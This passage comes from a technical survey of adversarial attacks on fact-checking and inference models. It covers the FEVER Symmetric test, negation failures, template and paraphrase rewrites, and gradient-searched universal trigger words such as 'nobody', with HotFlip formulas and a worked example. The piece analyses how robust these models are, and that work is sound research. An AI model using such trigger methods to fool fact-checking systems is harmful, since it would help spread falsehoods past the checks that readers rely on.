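The team did this for 239 original pairs, 99 SUPPORTED and 140 REFUTED, and ended up with 956 pairs. Two people labelled a sample of 285 and agreed with the intended labels 94% of the time. Some of the remaining labels look wrong. In the paper's first illustration, the evidence that Stanley Williams belonged to a street gang with roots in Los Angeles is labelled as supporting the claim that he moved from Cuba to California at 15. The evidence mentions neither Cuba nor his age, so the label under FEVER's cautious guidelines would be NOT ENOUGH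 INFO.

The team tested NSMN, BERT and ESIM, an older model that compares two sentences word by word.

| Model | Supported and refuted claims, FEVER development set | New Symmetric pairs |
|---|---|---|
| NSMN | 81.8% | 58.7% |
| ESIM | 80.8% | 55.9% |
| BERT | 86.2% | 58.3% |

The drop persisted when Schuster and colleagues later trained BERT five times with different random seeds; the model averaged 57.46% on the new pairs. They attribute the drop to the give-away phrases and tried to weaken the phrases' influence by reweighting the training claims.

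### Did the verifiers ignore the evidence?

Scores below 60% look barely better than a coin toss, but 50% is the wrong comparison. The table covers only the three new pairs in each group of four, and a claim-only model does worse than 50% on those if it did well on the originals. It gets exactly two of the four right, so if its accuracy on the originals is $a$, its accuracy on the new pairs is

$$\frac{2-a}{3}$$

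The team picked the originals from claims that NSMN had already judged correctly, so $a$ is 1 for NSMN. If it had ignored the evidence, it would have scored 33.3% on the new pairs. It scored 58.7%, which brings its average over all four pairs to 69%. To reach that average, it must have given the correct verdict for both pieces of evidence on at least 38% of the claims, so it used the evidence, but not nearly reliably enough.

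*Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) raises a more general objection to reading too much into claim-only scores. A claim-only model has to exploit whatever hints the wording offers, while a full verifier is a different model that might use the evidence instead. A claim-only score of 61.7% therefore shows that FEVER contains usable cues, but not that a verifier with evidence relies on them.

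They tested this on natural language inference, using examples that a partial-input or simple word-counting model had got right. They rewrote the context so that the correct label changed, but left the sentence containing the cues as it was. RoBERTa therefore had to go against the cues to answer correctly. It got about 73% right on 300 edited examples based on photo captions, compared with 91% on ordinary ones. They reasonably conclude that the model had learned to use the context, but an 18-point drop is substantial. When the label changed from neutral to entailment, one of the six possible changes, accuracy was only 42%.

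How much a model relies on partial input also depends on the dataset. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) replaced the premise with a random unrelated one and counted how often a model dropped its verdict of entailment or contradiction, as it should. On MNLI, a large inference dataset, models that saw only the hypothesis scored up to 61.66%, almost exactly the FEVER figure, and full models changed their verdicts in 47% to 82% of cases. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension dataset where partial input also reveals much about the answer, full models changed their answers in about 98% of cases or more. A claim-only score does not show how much a full model relies on the claim alone, so FEVER needed a direct test like the Symmetric set.

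Later results on that test are better. Thorne and Vlachos used an enlarged version in which every claim again appears with both supporting and refuting evidence. A model that ignored the evidence would score 50%. With no special treatment, BERT scored 74.77% and RoBERTa 78.34%, compared with 87% to 88% for both on FEVER itself.

The Symmetric test is less informative about why a verifier fails. Much of the new evidence is false in the real world, such as the sentence about Johnson and the Giants. A model that gives more weight to what it learned from Wikipedia than to the evidence provided will fail even if it has never relied on a negation word. Schuster and colleagues reasonably count this as a fault too, but their scores combine these two different faults.

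Balancing the phrases does not remove every shortcut, either. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes cues that appear only when a model combines the premise and the hypothesis. In the caption dataset, a hypothesis about a crying boy tends to be a contradiction if the premise ends in "camera", presumably because children smile for photographs. A hypothesis-only model misses this pattern, and a test that balances each phrase separately can still contain it.

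### The same test in Chinese

Zhang, Guo and Vlachos (2024), in *Do We Need Language-Specific Fact-Checking Models?*, repeated the experiment on CHEF, a dataset of real Chinese claims with annotated evidence. This time they used GPT-4 to write the contrary pairs, and obtained 750 new pairs from 250 originals. Two native speakers checked a sample and agreed with 89% of the labels.

The strongest cues in CHEF were topics, and negation was not a give-away. 92% of occurrences of "Ministry of Foreign Affairs" were in SUPPORTED claims, while words such as "virus", "vaccine" and "Taiwan" pointed to REFUTED. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Chinese fact-checkers tend to avoid criticising politics and economics and concentrate on everyday matters such as health. These cues come from what fact-checkers choose to check, so banning stock phrases would not remove them.

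Their best model, a version of DeBERTa pretrained on Chinese text, fell from 86.69% on the originals to 57.84% on the new pairs. The formula above gives the score that each model would have had if it had ignored the evidence:

| Model | Originals | New pairs | New pairs if it ignored evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese DeBERTa | 86.69% | 57.84% | 37.8% |
| Multilingual DeBERTa | 82.45% | 53.27% | 39.2% |
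| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 80.00% | 53.73% | 40.0% |
| Attention-based | 78.96% | 39.98% | 40.3% |
| Graph-based | 79.55% | 39.61% | 40.2% |
| BERT | 76.35% | 38.56% | 41.2% |

The bottom three score almost exactly what they would have scored without the evidence. This is about the strongest published sign that some verifiers judge by the claim alone, though a model that read the evidence and regularly misunderstood it could get the same result. Chinese DeBERTa scores 20 points above that level.

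GPT-3.5-Turbo lost 26 points, even though it can hardly have learned the dataset's cues from the only five CHEF examples in its prompt. Some of the drop must have another cause, perhaps evidence that contradicts what the model learned in training or pairs that are simply harder.

Some of the pairs are also faulty. One original claim gives the box-office total for the 2018 Spring Festival, while GPT-4's version gives a total for 2021, with matching evidence. After the swap, the 2021 figure is supposed to refute the 2018 claim, but it doesn't. The paper lists this example among DeBERTa's mistakes.

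### Too much weight on "not", or too little

A verifier may treat "not" as a sign that a claim is false, or it may judge the claim as if the word weren't there. Either error leads it to reject true negated claims. For example, if Johnson played only for the Giants according to the evidence, the verifier will still reject "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers".

| Claim | Correct verdict | "Not" taken as a sign of falsehood | "Not" ignored |
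|---|---|---|---|
| True, without negation | SUPPORTED | SUPPORTED | SUPPORTED |
| False, without negation | REFUTED | tends towards SUPPORTED | REFUTED |
| True, with negation | SUPPORTED | REFUTED | REFUTED |
| False, with negation | REFUTED | REFUTED | SUPPORTED |

False negated claims most clearly distinguish a model that treats negation as a sign of falsehood from one that ignores it, because only the first gets them right. The published Symmetric scores combine all the claims, so they can't be used to determine which habit FEVER's verifiers had. The phrase statistics make it more likely that they followed the cue, and later attackers used a model's gradients to find more trigger words.

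Seo, Moon and Lim (2025), in *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, ran a test that does separate them, on a task close to claim verification. Four small open models had to say whether a statement contained a hallucination, meaning something false or unfaithful to the accompanying text. GPT-4o inserted "not" into both true and false statements, which reversed their labels. The largest part of the dataset has 1,200 negated statements, half of them true. These percentages follow from the published counts of correct answers:

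| Model | False negated statements judged correctly | True negated statements judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 84% | 13% |
| Qwen3-4B | 78% | 6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 70% | 31% |

The models rejected most negated statements, both true and false, as one would expect if they treated negation as a sign of falsehood. Had they ignored the word "not", they would have accepted most of the false ones. The pattern is clearest in Mistral. Qwen3 and Llama-2 seem to have leaned towards "hallucinated" even before the negation was added, although the paper's counts for the original statements don't match its accuracy table.

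The models' mistakes are partly excusable because some of the statements are answers to questions, and negating a wrong answer often produces a sentence that is true but useless. If someone asks what a musician does for a living, "He is not a chef" is an odd reply, and a model might reject it for that reason.

Newer and larger models make the opposite mistake when they have to produce an answer. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When the model had answered the ordinary question correctly, GPT-5.6 Luna repeated that answer, here "Madrid", 52% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 repeated it 40% of the time. The rate ranged from 37% to 71% across the eight models, and was higher when models were more confident of the original answer.

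The team also traced the cause in four of the open models. Negation weakened the components that retrieve the original answer and strengthened others that promote an alternative of the same kind, such as another city. When the original answer had strong enough support, the models still gave it. This is a failure to process negation, and there was no sign that the models treated negation as a cue for falsehood. But people seldom ask what is not the capital of Spain, and a verifier has a different job, since it compares a finished claim with evidence and doesn't have to come up with an alternative. High repetition rates on such questions are therefore weak grounds for expecting the same models to misjudge a negated claim when given the evidence.

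## Rule-based rewrites and paraphrases

If verifiers depend on familiar wording, an attacker may be able to fool them by using a program to reword existing claims instead of writing new ones by hand. Thorne and colleagues tested this on the four best systems from the 2018 FEVER contest (UNC, UCLMR, Athene and Papelo) and two versions of the FEVER baseline. They generated claims in three ways, kept the original evidence, and checked samples by hand for faults. The method that caused the most failures also produced the most faulty claims, and it ranked last of the three.

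### Templates

Thousands of FEVER's single-fact claims have the same form. The words "is a" alone occur 14,254 times in the list of common phrases that Thorne later published. The team wrote 61 rules for the most frequent forms. Each rule picks out the two variable parts of a claim, such as X and Y in "X was directed by Y", and puts them into a new sentence. These rewrites start from the true claim "Bullitt was directed by Peter Yates":

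| Type of rule | New claim | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Label-preserving | Peter Yates is the director of Bullitt | SUPPORTED |
| Simple negation | Bullitt is not directed by Peter Yates | REFUTED |
| Complex negation | There is a movie called Bullitt which wasn't directed by Peter Yates | REFUTED |

A complex negation combines a negation with a new sentence structure. Both kinds of negation swap the SUPPORTED and REFUTED labels, and the team didn't apply them to NOT ENOUGH INFO claims. The rules produced 21,348 new claims from 9,999 FEVER claims.

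Most of the faulty claims came from sentences that the rule writers hadn't anticipated. For example, the rule for "X is a Y" turned "Chinatown's producer is a Gemini" into "There is a Gemini called Chinatown's producer". Other faults are harder to spot. One template in Thorne's longer list of rules is supposed to preserve the label, but it rewrites a claim that someone directed a film to say that the person "was involved in the production of" it. It turns the false claim that Phillip D'Antoni directed Bullitt into one that is at least partly true, since D'Antoni produced the film, but the label stays REFUTED.

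Even the correct claims can be stilted, such as "There exists a place that is where the person started living" to describe someone's birthplace. The templates therefore test whether a verifier can handle unfamiliar sentences, not whether it can handle the sentences people use to spread falsehoods.

### Rules learned from a model's errors

The second method looks for a model's weaknesses automatically. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, introduced these rules, known as SEARs, for tasks such as answering questions about pictures. Their procedure has five steps:

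1. A program translates a sentence into another language and back to get many rewordings, and looks for ones that change the model's answer.
2. It turns each successful change into replacement rules. If "Which color is it?" succeeds where the original had "What color is it?", it proposes replacing "What" with "Which", and also narrower rules, such as making the change only before a noun.
3. It discards rules that often seem to change the meaning. Replacing every "What" fails here because it also produces "Which is he doing?"
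4. It selects a small set of rules that cause many errors between them without duplicating one another.
5. A person reviews the selected rules and rejects the bad ones.

In the last step, Ribeiro and colleagues showed people with training in machine learning 20 rules for each task. These reviewers accepted an average of 17.3 rules for the task of judging film reviews, but only 8.7 for answering questions about pictures. Thorne and colleagues cite these acceptance rates but don't describe a similar review of their own rules, so they may have tested a weaker version of the method than Ribeiro and colleagues intended.

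They made three sets of SEARs. Two came from the errors of UNC's system, one on all 9,999 development claims and the other on a sample of 1,000. The third came from a model that classifies film reviews. The number of queries grows with the square of the number of claims, so generating the rules took more than two months for the full set of claims and about a day for the sample.

### Paraphrases from a dictionary

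For the third method, a program replaced nouns and adjectives with synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. It then translated the result into another language and back to smooth out the grammar. The team ranked the paraphrases by the probability the translation model assigned them and dropped the bottom quarter, as well as the top quarter, because some nonsensical sentences with many repeated words had very high scores.

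The program often chose a synonym for the wrong sense of a word. It also replaced some names with pronouns, which breaks FEVER's rules because nobody can look up a claim about an unnamed "he".

### Discounting the faulty claims

The team drew 1,000 claims from each method, with equal numbers of the three labels, and inspected about 100 per method to estimate what share were correct. Potency is the average failure rate multiplied by that share, as in the FEVER 2.0 contest.

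| Method | Failure rate | Claims correct | Potency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 63.16% | 89.5% | 56.53% |
| Unmodified claims | 44.79% | 97.0% | 43.46% |
| SEARs from UNC, all claims | 57.84% | 62.5% | 36.15% |
| SEARs from UNC, sample | 53.90% | 55.0% | 29.65% |
| SEARs from film reviews | 47.36% | 50.0% | 23.68% |
| WordNet paraphrases | 65.64% | 34.0% | 22.32% |

Every automatic method scored below the unmodified claims. Even these scores may be too high, because the multiplication is valid only if systems fail equally often on faulty and correct claims. A correct verdict on a mislabelled claim counts as a failure, which can raise the failure rate on faulty claims.

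If every faulty claim caused a failure, the systems would have failed on (63.16 − 10.5)/89.5, or 58.8%, of the correct template claims, still well above the 44.8% for unmodified claims. The same calculation gives 32.5% for the full set of SEARs. For the paraphrases, the faulty claims could account for all of the failures. The true figures are probably less extreme, but only the templates clearly made correct claims harder for the systems.

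Hand-written rules have two advantages. The writer chooses the new label together with the new wording, and correcting a bad rule fixes every claim it produced. In an earlier version of the experiment, Thorne and Vlachos checked 300 template claims and found 30 faulty ones, 21 of which called a person "it". Thorne's later rules use "they" for people.

Automatic search is also biased towards faulty claims because it selects edits that change the verdict, and edits that change a claim's meaning are likely to do that if the verifier is accurate. For example, SEARs often deleted the word "only". If someone was both an actor and a singer, the claim that they were only an actor is false, but deleting "only" makes it true.

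Thorne repeated the study in 2022 with 103 templates and a newer system based on RoBERTa, and some of the results fit this explanation. When the SEARs came from FEVER verifiers, 18% to 28% of the claims were correct, compared with 67% when they came from a film-review model. One of the learned rules replaced a claim's full stop with ", not a movie". In the 2019 study, however, the film-review rules were the least accurate of the three sets, so the evidence is mixed.

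Thorne also tried translating claims back and forth without the WordNet synonyms. This raised the share of correct paraphrases from 33% to 79%, so the synonyms had caused most of the errors. These simpler paraphrases had a potency of 36.8%, slightly higher than the 33.8% for unmodified claims, while the three groups of templates scored between 39% and 40%.

### Which systems suffered most

These are FEVER scores. The scores for ordinary claims come from Thorne and Vlachos and cover a different sample, so small differences mean little.

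| System | Ordinary claims | Templates | SEARs from UNC, all claims | WordNet paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papelo | 73.0% | 56.4% | 58.3% | 44.2% |
| UCLMR | 69.4% | 45.3% | 50.2% | 35.6% |
| UNC | 66.6% | 48.9% | 47.9% | 39.4% |
| Athene | 62.4% | 31.5% | 46.8% | 38.2% |
| Baseline with ESIM | 33.7% | 20.7% | 28.1% | 27.8% |
| Baseline with attention model | 28.6% | 18.3% | 21.8% | 20.7% |

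Templates hurt Athene most, halving its score, while UCLMR lost the most points on SEARs and paraphrases. The baselines lost less because their scores were lower to begin with.

Rewriting claims with templates lowered Papelo's score by 17.5 points from the 73.9% it scored on the original versions. This was the smallest drop among the four contest systems, partly because Papelo often answered NOT ENOUGH INFO. Thorne and colleagues describe the effect on Papelo as marginal, but they compared its score on the rewritten claims with the 57% it scored on different claims in the 2018 contest.

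The templates hurt performance mostly at the verdict step. They keep the names in a claim and mostly add common words, so recall (the share of the gold evidence that a system finds) fell by only five or six points for UNC, UCLMR and Athene. The baseline's two verifiers lost 20 and 23 points of accuracy even when given the gold evidence. When Thorne repeated the test under the same conditions, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 86.9% to 67.4%.

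Papelo was the exception, with recall falling from 71.5% to 50.0%. Its classifier also selects the evidence, so a rewrite that causes classification errors also makes the system miss evidence.

Thorne and Vlachos also separated the three types of template. Each cell shows accuracy on the original claims and then on the rewrites:

| System | Label-preserving | Simple negation | Complex negation |
|---|---|---|---|
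| UNC | 72% → 51% | 76% → 54% | 75% → 44% |
| UCLMR | 78% → 57% | 82% → 57% | 82% → 50% |
| Athene | 69% → 40% | 72% → 57% | 71% → 53% |
| Papelo | 74% → 59% | 69% → 43% | 69% → 30% |
| ESIM, gold evidence | 88% → 72% | 89% → 58% | 86% → 54% |
| Attention model, gold evidence | 89% → 77% | 89% → 57% | 89% → 49% |

Apart from Athene, the systems did worse on negation than on rewording. The last two rows give some idea of why. A verifier that ignored "not" would keep its old verdicts, so its accuracy would fall from 89% to about 11%, but both verifiers scored well above that. Scores around 50% could come from a model that treats negation as a sign of falsehood and rejects nearly every claim, or from one that accepts any claim sharing enough words with the evidence. Thorne and Vlachos suggest an explanation closer to the second. Accuracy broken down by label would distinguish the two, but they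 did not publish it.

Athene probably only appears to handle negation well. It labeled most of the rewrites SUPPORTED, which is correct for about half of the negated claims if their labels are roughly balanced. Papelo usually answered NOT ENOUGH INFO, which is never correct for a negated claim.

### Conversational wording

In *How Robust are Fact Checking Systems on Colloquial Claims?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021) tested rewrites that sound more like everyday speech than template-based ones do. They trained a language model on conversations about Wikipedia topics and used it to restate FEVER claims as someone might in a chat. For example, "Kung Fu Panda was released in theaters in 2006" became "Have you watched Kung Fu Panda? It came out in 2006."

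The model generated several hundred versions of each claim. Filters removed near-copies, versions that lost too many names, and versions that seemed to change the meaning, leaving about 6%. The team kept up to three of the most conversational remaining versions. People then checked every SUPPORTED and REFUTED claim in the test set.

The experiments tested two retrievers: WikiAPI, which matches words in the claim to Wikipedia pages, and Dense Passage Retrieval (DPR), which compares numerical representations of meaning. They also tested two verifiers, one built on BERT and one on CorefBERT, a variant trained to recognise when different words refer to the same thing.

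| Measure | FEVER wording | Conversational wording | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document recall, WikiAPI | 90.0% | 72.2% | 17.8 |
| Document recall, DPR | 84.0% | 79.6% | 4.4 |
| Accuracy with gold evidence, CorefBERT | 77.5% | 67.7% | 9.8 |
| Accuracy with gold evidence, BERT | 69.7% | 57.3% | 12.4 |
| Accuracy with WikiAPI, CorefBERT | 73.8% | 60.9% | 12.9 |
| Accuracy with WikiAPI, BERT | 67.5% | 53.2% | 14.3 |

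Filler words led WikiAPI to retrieve irrelevant pages. The pages it returned most often included those for the band Yes and the novel *There There*. DPR mostly avoided this problem, but the team had trained it on conversational claims, so it could have learned to ignore filler words such as "yeah".

Kim and colleagues call retrieval the weakest part of the system. That is true of WikiAPI's recall, but most of the lost accuracy came from the verdict step. With CorefBERT, 9.8 of the 12.9 points disappeared even when the verifier had gold evidence, so worse retrieval explains only about three. With BERT, it explains about two. (They also write that accuracy fell for every system, but CorefBERT with DPR scored 61.1% before and 61.0% after.)

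The drop at the verdict step is hard to interpret. Unfamiliar wording is a poor explanation, because the team had already trained the verifiers on conversational claims. Faulty labels may explain the drop better. When people judged a sample of claims against the gold evidence, they agreed with the label for 96% of the FEVER claims and 82% of the conversational versions. The test claims should have fewer faulty labels than that sample, because people had checked most of them, but the verifiers learned from about 410,000 unchecked claims.

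*BiCon-Gate* (Park and Zubiaga, 2026) did the opposite and made claims from conversations more explicit. Expanding contractions and restoring punctuation and capitals barely changed the results. Replacing pronouns with the names they stood for raised the first retriever's recall from 73.9% to 76.5%, but the full system's macro-F1 fell from 22.6% to 20.7%, so better retrieval does not guarantee better verdicts. The same edits slightly helped the verifier when it had gold evidence. However, full-system scores this low are weak evidence about stronger systems.

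### Testing whether a paraphrase keeps its meaning

All of these results depend on which rewrites count as the same claim. People usually judge this, but their judgments depend on what they are asked. Ribeiro and colleagues asked at least ten people to rate the similarity of two sentences from 1 to 5, and accepted a pair if the median rating was 4 or more. One accepted pair was "How many suitcases?" and "How many suitcases are sitting on the shelf?" The second question is narrower on its own, but the raters could see the picture, where both questions presumably had the same answer.

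Thorne's reviewers instead checked whether the original evidence still justified the label, which is closer to what matters for a verifier. NOT ENOUGH INFO claims have no evidence, so the reviewers asked whether the original claim implied the new one. A new claim can also pass this test when its label has changed. "Shakira is a Canadian singer" implies "Shakira is a singer", but Wikipedia supports the second claim, while the first is NOT ENOUGH INFO under FEVER's cautious rules.

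Requiring each sentence to imply the other would close that gap, and an NLI model can check this automatically. Kim and colleagues used a looser test, in which the original had to imply the rewrite but the rewrite only had to avoid contradicting the original. Their filter accepted "Yes, I use something called firefox for my desktop browser" as a version of "Firefox is a desktop browser". The original does not imply that the speaker uses Firefox, so the NLI model was wrong even by the looser standard. A two-way test could also reject rewrites whose only added information is harmless small talk.

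Using an NLI model to filter rewrites creates a further problem because a verifier is much the same kind of model. If both make the same mistake on a certain wording, the filter may throw out valid rewrites that would have exposed the verifier's weakness.

Similarity scores are the third option. Ribeiro and colleagues compared the probability that their translation model would turn a sentence $x$ into the paraphrase $x'$ with the probability that it would return $x$ unchanged:

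$$S(x,x') = \min\left(1, \frac{P(x'\mid x)}{P(x\mid x)}\right)$$

They treated a sentence and its paraphrase as equivalent if the score was at least 0.0008, a threshold they chose using human judgments. A rule that replaced "on" with "in" passed this test, even though it changes "What is on?", asked about some lights, to "What is in?" The score also favours paraphrases that keep the original sentence structure, so it can miss good ones that reorder the whole sentence.

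Park and Zubiaga combined the automatic tests into a score that gives a weight of 0.4 to two-way entailment, 0.4 to the absence of contradiction and 0.2 to similarity. Similarity has the lowest weight because two sentences can look very similar even when their meanings differ in a small but important way. When they used the original claim wherever a rewrite scored too low, the full system's macro-F1 rose to 23.2%, slightly above the 22.6% it had reached without rewriting.

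## Universal trigger words found by gradient search

Writing templates requires guessing which sentences will be difficult for a verifier, and searching for SEARs is slow. An attacker with white-box access can more quickly find words that are likely to change a verdict by using the model's gradients, which measure how its output would change if the input changed slightly.

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, used gradients to find universal triggers, which they define as sequences of tokens that make a model give a chosen prediction when added to any input from a dataset. In practice, a trigger works on many inputs but not all. For example, putting "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of positive film reviews cut a model's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%.

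Finding a trigger by gradient search requires access to a model's internals, but anyone can then copy the words and use them without that access. The same words often work on other models too.

The attacker first picks a target label $\tilde{y}$, such as REFUTED, and then looks for the trigger $t$ with the lowest average loss over the inputs $x$:

$$\arg\min_{t}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[L(\tilde{y}, f(t; x))\right]$$

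Here $f(t;x)$ is the model's output when the trigger comes before the input. The loss $L$ is low when the model gives the target label a high probability.

### Ranking words with HotFlip

RoBERTa's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so trying each one in front of 1,000 claims would take about 50 million predictions. Wallace and colleagues avoided this by adapting HotFlip, a method that Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) developed mainly for swapping single characters.

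A model represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Let $e$ be the embedding of the current trigger word and $e'$ that of a possible replacement. A first-order Taylor approximation estimates the new loss by extending the slope at $e$ in a straight line:

$$L(e') \approx L(e) + (e'-e)^{\top}\nabla_{e}L$$

The current loss $L(e)$ is the same for every candidate, so the most promising replacement is the one that minimises the second term:

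$$\arg\min_{e' \in V}\; (e'-e)^{\top}\nabla_{e}L$$

$V$ is the set of embeddings in the vocabulary. One forward and one backward pass through the model give the gradient $\nabla_{e}L$ for a batch of claims. Scoring each candidate then takes only one dot product.

Suppose the current trigger is "the", whose embedding is (0.2, 0.1). The average loss for REFUTED is 2.0, and its gradient is (0.5, −1.0). The numbers in this example are invented, and real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions.

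| Candidate | Embedding | Difference from "the" | Score | Estimated loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | (−0.6, 0.9) | (−0.8, 0.8) | −1.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| only | (−0.2, 0.5) | (−0.4, 0.4) | −0.6 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| also | (0.6, −0.1) | (0.4, −0.2) | 0.4 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

The score for "never" is (−0.8 × 0.5) + (0.8 × −1.0) = −1.2, the best of the three, but "only" has the lowest actual loss. The approximation is reliable only close to the current embedding, and other words may be far from it. Wallace and colleagues therefore use the scores to make a shortlist, run the model on the shortlisted words and keep those with the lowest actual loss. They then repeat the process from the new trigger.

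This procedure does nothing to preserve the meaning of the input. Ebrahimi and colleagues warned about this when they tried HotFlip on whole words, since replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review should change the model's answer. They allowed a swap only if the two words had similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and they did not replace common function words. With those rules, they could produce only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the reviews the model had classified correctly.

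### One word against inference models

Wallace and colleagues also put a single word in front of the hypothesis to attack natural language inference models trained on photo captions. They used the gradients of two models to find the words and tested whether the attack transferred to a third. On examples whose correct label was entailment, the word "nobody" cut accuracy from about 90% to 0.5% or less on all three models. One model labelled 99.43% of these examples as contradictions.

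It's hard to say that the models were wrong, because a reader who tried to make sense of the ungrammatical "Nobody there are animals outdoors" would probably take it as a denial. For the sentiment attack, the team banned words that express a sentiment, because adding "amazing" would be a trivial way to make a bad review look good. They describe no similar ban on negations for the inference attack.

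The errors caused by the trigger "championship" are harder to justify, because the word doesn't negate anything. It reduced accuracy on entailment examples to below 1% on all three models. A careful reader might answer "neutral" if the caption didn't mention a championship, and this would also count as an error. Even so, such a large effect from one stray word suggests that the models relied heavily on individual words.

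The team found that the trigger words were strongly associated with their target labels in the training data. They then picked words from those statistics, without using gradients. Putting "no", "tv" or "naked" in front of entailment examples reduced one model's accuracy to between 1.45% and 3.77%. An attacker could therefore have done about as well on this dataset by counting words, as Schuster and colleagues did with FEVER's give-away phrases.

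The attack was much weaker on contradictions, where the average drop was 8 to 19 points. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models tended to answer entailment when the two sentences shared many words. A fixed trigger can't increase that overlap, because it doesn't depend on the premise. If claim verifiers have the same tendency, trigger words are more useful for discrediting true claims than for getting false ones accepted.

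### Triggers against a FEVER verifier

Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, applied the method to a RoBERTa verifier trained on FEVER. They searched for single words to put in front of claims, with a separate search for each label change, such as SUPPORTED to REFUTED or REFUTED to NOT ENOUGH INFO.

The verifier's macro F1 was 0.866 without triggers and 0.602 on average with them. When the triggers pushed supported claims towards REFUTED, its F1 was only 0.060. Every claim in that test should be SUPPORTED, so the verifier cannot give this verdict wrongly. If the score is the F1 for the SUPPORTED label, it depends only on the share $r$ of claims that the verifier still labels correctly:

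$$F_1 = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

An F1 of 0.060 then means that the verifier got only about 3% of the claims right.

However, eight of the 18 top triggers were negation words. Negating a true claim makes REFUTED the right answer, but the experiment still counts that answer as wrong, so even a perfect verifier would score close to zero on such claims.

The low score is therefore poor evidence of a weakness. To address this, Atanasova and colleagues changed the search to discourage triggers that alter a claim's meaning.

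### A penalty for changing the meaning

The revised search uses a second model, which rates how similar two sentences are in meaning on a scale from 0 to 5. It compares the original claim with the version that has a trigger in front. The search now looks for a word that lowers the verifier's loss for the target label and also lowers the second model's loss for the highest similarity rating:

$$\arg\min_{w \in V}\left( (e_w - e_a)^{\top}\nabla_{e_a}L + (o_w - o_a)^{\top}\nabla_{o_a}L' \right)$$

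Each term in this formula is a HotFlip score, where $a$ is the current trigger word and $w$ is a candidate replacement. The verifier has embeddings $e$ and loss $L$, and the similarity model has embeddings $o$ and loss $L'$.

To continue the invented example, suppose the similarity scores are 1.5 for "never", 0.3 for "only" and 0.1 for "also". Adding these to the verifier's scores gives 0.3, −0.3 and 0.5. "Never" ranked first on the verifier's scores alone, but "only" now ranks first because "never" has a larger penalty for changing the meaning.

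This example also shows a weakness of the method, because adding "only" can make a true claim false. The formula adds the two scores, so a word that changes the meaning can still score highest if it has a large enough effect on the verifier.

The new objective made the attack much weaker. The verifier's average F1 was 0.763, compared with 0.602 under the original search. For supported claims pushed towards REFUTED, F1 rose from 0.060 to 0.702, which by the formula above means the verifier labelled about 54% of those claims correctly instead of 3%.

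Much of the original success probably came from words that changed the claims' meaning. The penalty may also have excluded some words that fooled the verifier without changing the meaning, so the difference between the two searches doesn't exactly measure the share of successes that came from changed meanings.

### Fluent claims written around the triggers

A stray word in front of a claim is easy to spot, even if the claim's meaning is still clear. Atanasova and colleagues therefore trained GPT-2, the language model that TMLab had adapted for FEVER 2.0, to write claims from FEVER evidence and trigger words. They wanted each claim to be fluent, contain a trigger and have a known label.

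The verifier's F1 was 0.534 on claims written around triggers from the original search, and 0.635 when the triggers came from the search with the similarity objective. Both scores are lower than the averages for bare triggers, but this doesn't establish that fluent claims are the stronger attack, because these are new claims rather than the old ones with a word added. They may be harder for other reasons, and GPT-2 may have failed to give them the intended label.

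Human annotators' labels often differed from the intended ones, with a macro F1 of only 58.9 out of 100. In one printed example, GPT-2 wrote "Romani have moved to the Americas during home game" from evidence that some Romani have migrated to the Americas since the 19th century. The evidence supports the first part, but the ending is meaningless, so the whole sentence has no clear verdict.

Another example is "Uganda has endless borders", from evidence that Uganda is in the African Great Lakes region. Taken literally, the claim is false because no country has endless borders. But the evidence doesn't mention the length of Uganda's borders, so an annotator following FEVER's cautious guidelines could reasonably choose NOT ENOUGH INFO. A verifier's answer to such a claim is therefore a very poor measure of how well it weighs evidence.

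The annotators' score puts the verifier's results in a different light. F1 stays the same when the two sets of labels swap places, so a verifier that agreed with the annotators on every claim would itself score 0.589 against the intended labels. RoBERTa's 0.534 is only 5.5 points lower. Its 0.635 on the other set is higher, which would mean that it matched the intended labels better than people did. (This assumes that the claims the annotators checked are typical of both sets.)

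The results provide little information about the correctly labelled claims. If we treat the F1 scores as accuracies, then out of 1,000 generated claims, roughly 589 have the right label and 411 the wrong one, and the verifier matches the intended label on about 534.

- If all 534 matches are on correctly labelled claims, the verifier is right on 534 of 589, or 91%. The attack has had no visible effect.
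- If the verifier also matches the wrong label on all 411 faulty claims, only 123 matches remain for the other 589. It is right on just 21% of them, and the attack is devastating.

The truth is probably between these extremes, but the overall scores aren't enough to determine where. That requires the verifier's accuracy on only the claims that people had confirmed. Later measures of validity, such as *AtomEval* (2026), address this kind of problem.

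With the doubtful claims removed, the most defensible result is the average drop from 0.866 to 0.763 for triggers found using the similarity objective. Even this drop may be too large, because the objective doesn't guarantee that a claim keeps its label. It is still reasonable to believe that some harmless words mislead this verifier, but the experiment doesn't show that one such word can reverse its verdict on most claims.

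Liu and colleagues describe the attack more favorably in their survey, writing that it keeps claims grammatical and coherent and is particularly effective at changing verdicts from SUPPORTED to REFUTED. This description combines the best results of two different experiments. The attack nearly always changed verdicts in that direction when trigger words, many of them negations, were simply placed in front of claims. The fluent sentences came from a separate experiment with GPT-2, and they often had the wrong label.

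### Universal triggers and language models

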